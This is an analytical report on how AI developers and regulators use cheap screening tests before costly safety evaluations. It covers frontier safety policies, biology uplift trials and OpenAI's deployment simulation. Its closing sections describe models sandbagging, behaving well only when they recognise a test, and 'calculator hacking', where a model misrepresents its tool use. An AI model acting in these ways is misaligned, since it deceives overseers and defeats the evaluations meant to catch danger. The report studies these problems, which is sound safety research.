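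AI agents now produce code faster than people can comfortably review it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that AI generates 75% of new code at Google. Human review is becoming the scarce and expensive step in the pipeline, so companies have more reason to put a cheaper check before it or to skip it.

Zhong and colleagues studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. A pull request is a proposed change that someone must accept before it joins the shared code. In many projects, reviews that AI agents started, or that involved several agents, reached decisions faster than reviews by people alone. Review quality did not improve, and most combinations of human and AI reviewers carried a higher risk of poor review.

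Both results depend on how the researchers measured them. They divided the time to a decision by the number of lines changed, so two days spent on a 2,000-line change counts as four times faster than two days on a 500-line change. Reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, which could account for some of the apparent speed. The researchers judged quality by warning signs, not by actual faults. One warning sign was that the same reviewer handled at least half of a programmer's changes, which will be true of almost any AI reviewer that a project runs on every change.

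Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, measured how often changes that people had accepted needed a fix within 30 days. The rate was 3.7% for changes by AI agents and 2.3% for changes by people. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the change also submitted about 70% of the fixes, so a blind spot in the agent could affect the repair as well.

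The agents' changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of tasks. A fault is fixed only if somebody finds it, so closer attention to agents' work could have raised the agents' figure.

Lack of review could have contributed to the gap. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. More recently, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. It averaged the rates across projects so that the largest ones would not dominate, which may explain part of the difference between the two findings.

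These figures don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the changes. Neither do acceptance rates, which ranged from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that agents' changes may pass review faster because they are narrower, and that people may give Codex simpler tasks. An AI company would learn more about whether its reviewers still catch faults by planting some and counting how many they find.

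### When a company can't roll back

Skipping tests, replacing approval boards with lighter review and releasing in stages all make more sense when a company can reverse its mistakes cheaply. The expected harm from a missed fault is roughly

harm per day at full release × share of users exposed × days until rollback

Suppose a fault would do 100 units of harm a day at full release. If only 5% of users have the new version and the company withdraws it after half a day, the harm is 2.5 units. A test that costs 20 units per release and catches one such fault in every 100 releases is not worth running, since it prevents an average of only 0.025 units of harm per release. But if the company can't withdraw the product and the fault harms everyone for a year, the same test prevents an average of 365 units per release.

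Rollback has limits even for ordinary software. arc42's *Canary deployment* notes that a company can return all traffic to the old version immediately, but any data the new version has written may still cause problems. A developer that hosts its own AI model can also restore an earlier version, but can't undo what people did with the new one. If the model has helped someone find a flaw in widely used software or work out how to make a toxin, that person still has the knowledge and can share it.

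Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is even harder to reverse. The developer can take down the download page or publish a safer version, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep running the model on their own computers. Releasing the weights to a few partners first doesn't work like a normal staged rollout, because a single leak can make the release permanent.

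Staged rollout is also poor at detecting rare misuse. A canary that fails 20% of requests is easy to spot. But if one user in a million would use a model to cause a disaster, a first group of 10,000 people has only about a 1% chance of including such a user, so a trial without incidents provides almost no evidence about the danger. The developer would need about three million users for a 95% chance of including at least one, and its monitoring would still have to detect the misuse in time to stop it.

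## What AI company frameworks and laws let a cheap test decide

A developer that can't recall a dangerous model has to decide before release which models need the costly tests. AI companies have been publishing policies on this since September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve policies by December 2025. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company guards against it. Nine also cover when or how often the company evaluates its models. Under these policies, the result of a cheap test may trigger a costly one, exempt the model from it or postpone it, and the wording doesn't always make clear which.

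### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

The clearest rules are in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies whose models are well behind the most capable ones. Such a company can rely on low-cost benchmarks as long as its model stays below the cut-offs for general abilities, such as mathematics and programming, and for skills related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The company must also not have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data. If the model reaches any cut-off, the full process takes effect immediately.

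METR leaves the cut-off scores blank for each company to fill in, but says they should be well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A cut-off of 40% would therefore flag even models that scored well below GPT-4o.

This is a clear-on-pass sequence whose screen is deliberately oversensitive. If each of six benchmarks wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, about 26% of harmless models will go through the full process unnecessarily. That is tolerable for a company with only a few models a year.

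After a flag, the responsible team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company that the heavier measures now apply, whether or not anyone agrees that the flag is worrying. A company could still ignore its own rule, as some executives did in the experiments on failing products, but the auditor would know that it had.

In the full process, evaluators look for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do, and try to show that this model can't do them even with further training and good tools. A committee and an outside organisation then make the final decision. The company has to halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the process that its security matches the model's abilities.

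The company repeats the process at least every six months, and for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one that went through it. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods, so three times the computation with methods three times as efficient counts as nine times. If two successive models each triple the effective compute, the first can skip the process under the compute rule, but the second cannot, because it has nine times the effective compute of the last model that had the full evaluation. The six-month rule covers gains that need little extra training, such as better prompts and tools.

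METR warns that the heavier measures may not be adequate for the most advanced developers. The reference date is also a problem now, because a new model from even a modest company could beat the leading models of early 2024. But moving the date forward would weaken the screen. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, so it was reassuring if a model was well behind them. It is much less reassuring if a model is well behind those of late 2026, since some of them have crossed their developers' danger thresholds.

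### "No stronger than a model already cleared"

Larger developers often compare a new model with one they have already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes this practice among the Forum's member companies and calls it a relative capability assessment. The comparison relies mostly on automated benchmarks, takes days, and is often sufficient for models that are behind the frontier or only slightly better than their predecessors.

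If the earlier test doesn't settle the question, a bottleneck assessment usually comes next. Experts identify a skill that attackers currently lack, such as hands-on laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model can supply it. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks. A threat simulation, which may include an uplift study, comes last and costs the most. The Forum adds that developers often run these assessments in parallel or go back and forth between them.

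Developers may exempt models from even the benchmarks if they were trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the models are specialised in something like biological sequences. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically skip the whole procedure for models they expect to remain well below the frontier. These companies are relying on a forecast instead of a screening test, and an error in the forecast can go unnoticed.

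The reasoning behind a relative assessment is valid. If the old model was safe to release, and the new one can do nothing dangerous that the old one couldn't, then releasing the new one in the same way should be safe too. Lower benchmark scores are evidence for the second condition but don't prove it. A model might do worse on general science questions and still be better at interpreting photographs of a failed experiment. The Forum therefore says that a new ability of this kind may need a thorough assessment even if the model's general scores are below the frontier.

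A low score can also be wrong because the model refused to answer, the testers set it up badly, or the model underperformed on purpose. The Forum recommends treating an unexpectedly low result as a possible reason for more testing.

If the old model was safe only because of filters on users' requests, the comparison holds only if the new model has equally good filters. Even then, the company can't use it to judge whether releasing the new model's weights is safe, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters. The old model's clearance also becomes less reliable as users discover better prompts and tools, so the Forum suggests leaving a margin or giving results an expiry date.

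Small improvements can also add up without prompting a full test. Suppose each new model scores 3% higher than the one before, and each time the developer treats the difference as negligible. After ten models, the score is 34% higher than that of the only model anyone tested fully. Comparing every model with the last fully tested one, as METR's template does for compute, prevents this. Even then, treating a small difference as negligible is much safer far from a threshold than close to it, where a small rise in score could mean the model has crossed it.

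A bottleneck assessment may clear a model that reliably fails at one essential skill, because that model shouldn't be able to guide a novice through the whole task. The result can be wrong if the experts picked the wrong skill or if an attacker can get the missing help from a second model. A model that fails now may also succeed with next year's tools.

If the model can get past every bottleneck that experts have identified, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution instead of running a simulation. Skipping the simulation after the cheaper bottleneck test flags a model is much safer than skipping it after the test raises no concern, because the likely error is adding unnecessary safeguards to a harmless model. However, the developer loses some of the best evidence on whether the safeguards are strong enough.

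### OpenAI's quick tests and deep dives

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "scalable evaluations", which are mostly automated and can keep pace with frequent releases. Occasional "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, check whether the scalable evaluations are right. Each scalable evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or has not reached that level, or ask for a deep dive. A model with reassuring results can therefore skip the deep dive, but only after this review.

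The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2, from April 2025, ties testing to deployments. OpenAI said it emphasized scalable tests because advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, with less additional training. That is a good argument against relying on a compute trigger alone, but it doesn't explain why the deep dives have no fixed schedule. If the deep dives are supposed to validate the scalable tests, outsiders need to know when they were last done.

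The framework is stricter about models that might hold back during tests. OpenAI must either find a way to draw out the model's real ability or assume a conservative upper limit on what it could have scored.

OpenAI warned the public about Astra, the model it released as GPT-6 Astra, after a few days of internal evaluations and on the opinions of experts. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It did not wait for further evaluations, which had confirmed the rating by September 1, 25 days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

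Under version 2, a Critical rating means OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which is a narrower step than halting development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A cheap test can have very expensive consequences, which gives a company a reason to dispute the result.

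Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, though the company was still applying its Critical threshold in September. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the existing version, promised stricter requirements for deciding that a risk has been sufficiently reduced. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that version's structure more sensible but objected that the company never said how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. It concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

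### Anthropic's move away from fixed triggers

Anthropic's rules used to be closer to METR's template. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, specified the tests in advance and required a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months of other improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a history of the changes since then.

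In October 2024, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because its most accurate tests kept changing and a fixed list might miss new risks or be too cautious. Previously, a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have required stronger safeguards. Now it would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of those safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first set, was not dangerous enough to justify more.

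Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The largest change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

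Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months rather than with each release. A model released between reports gets its own analysis if Anthropic determines that it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for this. If Anthropic judges that the new model is only slightly better, its full risk analysis can therefore be delayed for months, although the company may still test it and publish a system card. The policy also doesn't specify how thorough the earlier analysis must have been, so a short passage about one model in a system card could be enough to make that model part of the comparison for the next release.

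The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust need to approve only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models would pose anyway.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if, for example, the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that may be largely due to research done by AI. No cheap benchmark measures that directly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible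 that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

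A Risk Report must have outside review only if it is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold, or if the trust asks for a review. It isn't clear whether a threshold met by expectation applies to any current model.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures (version 3.0, quoted by METR). Each early-warning evaluation has an alert threshold low enough to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan.

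The right score for the alert depends on how often the company tests. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 70, and scores can rise by five points a month. The company then needs an alert at 55 if it tests every three months, or at 40 if it tests every six. Under the first version of the framework, from 2024, the company aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further tuning. Later versions have it test its most powerful models "regularly", so outsiders can't easily judge whether the alerts leave enough time. Even a generous margin may be too small if an ability appears suddenly.

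### What European and Californian law requires

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the EU market. Earlier in development, it can use lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points that it defines by time, training compute or stage of development. Worrying results should lead to a broader or deeper assessment. METR quotes another provision that requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached and that later tests can detect.

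The Code also lets a company treat a new model as similarly safe to a reference model that has been through a proper risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no differences in design, abilities or safeguards that would raise the risk. If these conditions are met, the company can do without the independent outside evaluators that the Code otherwise expects and skip some regular updates to its report for the EU's AI Office.

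These conditions address several weaknesses of a simple benchmark comparison. They still depend on what the company knows and foresees, and outside evaluators might have understood the model differently from the company that excused it from their evaluation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) contains much less about test order. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

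SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a company must run, how long they should take, or which results rule out a release. It requires a company to finish an uplift study before releasing a model only if the company promised to do so in its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

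When the law enforces a company's own promises, the company has a reason to promise less. A firm that commits to an uplift study at every fourfold rise in compute can break the law by skipping one, but it could hardly violate a commitment to test "as appropriate". The most detailed policies may also fall partly outside the law. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes but says its internal practices go further.

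### Vague triggers and the case for discretion

These policies were originally meant partly to force companies to act. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains that a rule against training a model with a certain ability before the safeguards exist should push the company to build them quickly. A vague trigger exerts much less pressure, because a developer under a deadline can nearly always argue that its new model is not "significantly" better than the last. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the policy still relies largely on self-reporting. It also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

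The companies also have a reasonable case, because benchmarks go out of date. A threshold chosen two years ago may trigger weeks of testing for a harmless model or miss a danger that nobody had thought of. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, uses qualitative thresholds because the methods are still developing. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about fixing test plans in advance, since testers often discover an experiment's flaws only when they run it. Companies can also game numerical thresholds, for example by stopping at 3.9 times the compute when testing is required at four. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep.

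Discretion can also make a company more cautious. Anthropic's policy says that it may pause even in situations its specific commitments don't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up. But Anthropic can also resume at its own discretion. In the same month, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which had loosened its own fixed rules and was now asking for rules that would bind everyone.

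Most arguments for flexibility concern the content of the full evaluation, where expert judgment is hard to replace. They are weaker arguments against a fixed schedule. Anthropic complained in 2024 that three months was too short, which is a reason to set the interval at six months. A company could revise its tests as often as it liked and still promise a full evaluation at a stated interval, measured from the last model that had one. Of the documents in the table, only METR's template sets both a compute trigger and a calendar limit for full evaluations.

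| Document | Trigger or cheap result | Next step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template | Model reaches any benchmark cut-off or has special chemical or biological training | Full evaluation, repeated at 4× effective compute and at least every six months | Starts automatically; a committee and an outside organisation judge the results |
| Frontier Model Forum, relative assessment | Model scores no higher than one already cleared | Developer usually skips costlier assessments | Decision-makers whom the developer appoints |
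| Frontier Model Forum, bottleneck assessment | Model gets past every known bottleneck | Precautionary safeguards or a threat simulation | Decision-makers whom the developer appoints |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Quick test reaches its indicative threshold | Safeguards, a deep dive or a finding that the model is below the danger level | Safety Advisory Group recommends; company leadership approves or rejects safeguards |
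| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Released model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | Separate risk analysis; otherwise the next report, due every three to six months | Anthropic; its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Early-warning test reaches its alert threshold | Closer assessment and a response plan | Google's internal governance bodies |
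| EU Code of Practice | Model scores no higher than a safe reference model and has no known extra risks | Developer can skip independent outside evaluation | Developer, which reports to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model; no test score specified | Published summary of risk assessments | Developer, under its own framework |

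## How well cheap AI tests predict costly ones

Most of these policies let a developer skip or postpone a costly test if a cheap one gives a reassuring result. This is safe only if the cheap result predicts what the costly test would have found, and researchers have checked that directly in only a few areas. The best evidence comes from biology for dangerous abilities and from ordinary ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour.

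### Biology questions and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of practical questions about laboratory problems, some with images. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. If the test predicts how much a model helps in practice, novices with access to such a model should do much better at laboratory work than novices without it.

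Two studies from February 2026 looked for that effect with models from mid-2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, so a model's score can overstate how well a novice will do with it. The study measured success with benchmark questions, so it couldn't show whether anyone could do the physical work.

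Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other half had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

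| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and its one-sided p-value of 0.025 would roughly double in a two-sided test. Participants with AI access did get further, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model combining all the tasks, AI access made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

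Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models with strong benchmark scores helped participants so little. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task. About 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

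*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing estimates from written tests and laboratory work directly, because they measure different things. The ratio of 4.16 to 1.4 therefore doesn't show that benchmarks exaggerate uplift threefold. The laboratory trial was too small for such a low success rate, and would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI access had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers also supplied the materials and equipment, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

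The benchmarks flagged these models, but the trial did not confirm the danger. This looks like a false alarm, although the trial was too small to settle it. A miss, in which a low-scoring model still gave substantial help, would be a more serious error. Neither study could detect one, because participants chose freely among several strong models and no group had only weak ones.

Novices' lack of skill may also matter less as laboratories become more automated. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that combine biology and software, and the leading models match or exceed experts. Its developers also had OpenAI's o4-mini write and run a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. This shows that a model can do such work outside a benchmark, but one success isn't enough to show how well the benchmark score predicts that ability.

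The laboratory trial was still useful for judging risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would accompany a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

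### When every new model scores high

A benchmark saturates when every new model scores so high that the benchmark can no longer show that an ability is absent. A low score may help to rule out a danger, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide someone through it. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, as the laboratory trial showed. Once every model scores above the cut-off, the screen flags all of them and no longer reduces the number of full evaluations. Its sensitivity is then perfect, but its specificity is zero.

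This has already happened with much of the biology testing. Experts average 0.221 on the VCT, and Anthropic reported a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. The model also exceeded Anthropic's 0.80 mark on both of the company's long virology tasks. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test "appears saturated" and used simulated people as targets.

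A test can also become useless without saturating. Anthropic plans to drop the test of evading DNA suppliers' screening because it doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work. The automatic grader may reject some valid designs and accept others that would not produce a working virus. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten viruses, but these doubts make that low score less reassuring than it would normally be.

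Small differences between high scores are also weak evidence that a new model is no stronger than one the company has already cleared. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the VCT, compared with 0.57 for the earlier Mythos Preview. On one of the long virology tasks, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.77 because Mythos 5 gave shorter answers that left out steps the marking scheme rewarded. But an outside panel judged Mythos 5 more capable overall, and in an exercise on crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists using the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was significantly more capable in biology and chemistry, but that it was much harder to say whether the model could replace rare experts.

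A developer that looked only at those two scores could have skipped the human tests that showed the improvement. Some of Anthropic's newer automated tests, which use unpublished biological data, detected gains, so the problem was with the older tests, not automation itself.

The ranking of two models can depend on how a company runs the benchmark. On the older version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but they would matter under a rule that excuses a model from further testing if it scores no higher than another.

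Developers can write harder tests or raise the cut-off, but once models outperform nearly all experts, human scores offer little basis for comparison. A higher cut-off needs new evidence about how much danger a given score represents. Trials can supply that evidence, but they are slow. A four-person team spent more than a year setting up the laboratory trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

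Money was less of an obstacle. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models now beat most benchmarks within months. METR's researcher on the trial proposes running a trial about every six months, testing several models at once, and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. This schedule would work only if a developer could tighten its safeguards after an unwelcome result, so it would not suit a model whose weights people can download.

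Some developers compromise by running smaller, quicker trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either an early version of the company's Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The trial had no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant, but Reflection used it as one input in judging the added risk of releasing Beam. Anthropic's chemistry trial for Mythos 5 compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. A trial this small can detect a very large effect, but finding no difference is weak grounds for clearing a model.

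### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

Misbehaviour is easier to forecast and then check, because a developer can see what a model does after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools or producing disallowed sexual content. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which OpenAI checks by running the same grader on real conversations after release.

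The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at that model's real rates, but the forecasts used a method that was changed after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

In its best-known result, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). All 13 involved disallowed content whose real rate had changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% runs from about 64% to nearly 100%, even if the cases were independent. With other kinds of misbehaviour included, the method correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

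Predicting the actual rate was harder. The table shows how often the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer to the actual rate than two simpler forecasts were.

| Type of misbehaviour | Closer than the usual difficult prompts | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

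In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. Overall, the simulation did not significantly outperform the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It did better when behaviour changed a lot, which is when a forecast is most useful, but a developer doesn't learn which rates have changed until after release.

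The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed one suspected cause, but can only measure how much that helped by forecasting for later models.

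Researchers can also use the method to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. An automated audit of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

Another weakness is that the same grader produces both the forecast and the figure used to check it. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will appear accurate. The comparison therefore tests whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones, but not whether the grader detects every kind of harm.

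### Agents and outside testers

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and records of earlier tool use. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

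So the simulated sessions look realistic, at least when judged by a model of the same generation as the one imitating the tools. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, misbehaviour rates were also similar to the real ones. A harder test would compare forecasts for a new agent with its behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues made such forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not check them against later results.

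Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models to forecast how often the models misbehave in real use. Nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is close enough to separate common problems from rare ones but not to set a precise limit. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

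They also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, and the ranking almost perfectly matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misbehaviour (a rank correlation of 0.97 across 11 models). Ordinary conversations may therefore reveal dangerous tendencies, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as made-up facts, in which case both tests measure general quality. Agreement between two cheap tests can't show which explanation is right.

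Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested ten-question versions of benchmarks and found that they give nearly the same scores as the full versions. But if a full benchmark predicts real harm poorly, its short version will too.

### Behaviour too rare to see

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT has so many users that much rarer behaviour could still occur every day. Simulating more conversations helps, but a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

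Williams and colleagues suggest choosing risky conversations more often than chance would and giving each one less weight in the final estimate. For example, testers might include every conversation about dangerous chemicals but only one in 100 about cooking, and count each cooking conversation 100 times. This gives more information about rare failures for the same number of replies. The method depends on testers knowing which conversations are risky, and the researchers have not yet shown that it works.

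Old conversations may not contain the trigger, because people might ask a more capable model for things they never asked its predecessor, or use new tools that the old product lacked. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, although early experiments with longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

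### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a screen less accurate without changing the score. A model that behaves well only during tests will pass behavioural tests, and one that deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) will appear less capable than it is.

Williams and colleagues gave fresh copies of GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from six kinds of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. They often relied on simple clues, such as exam-style questions.

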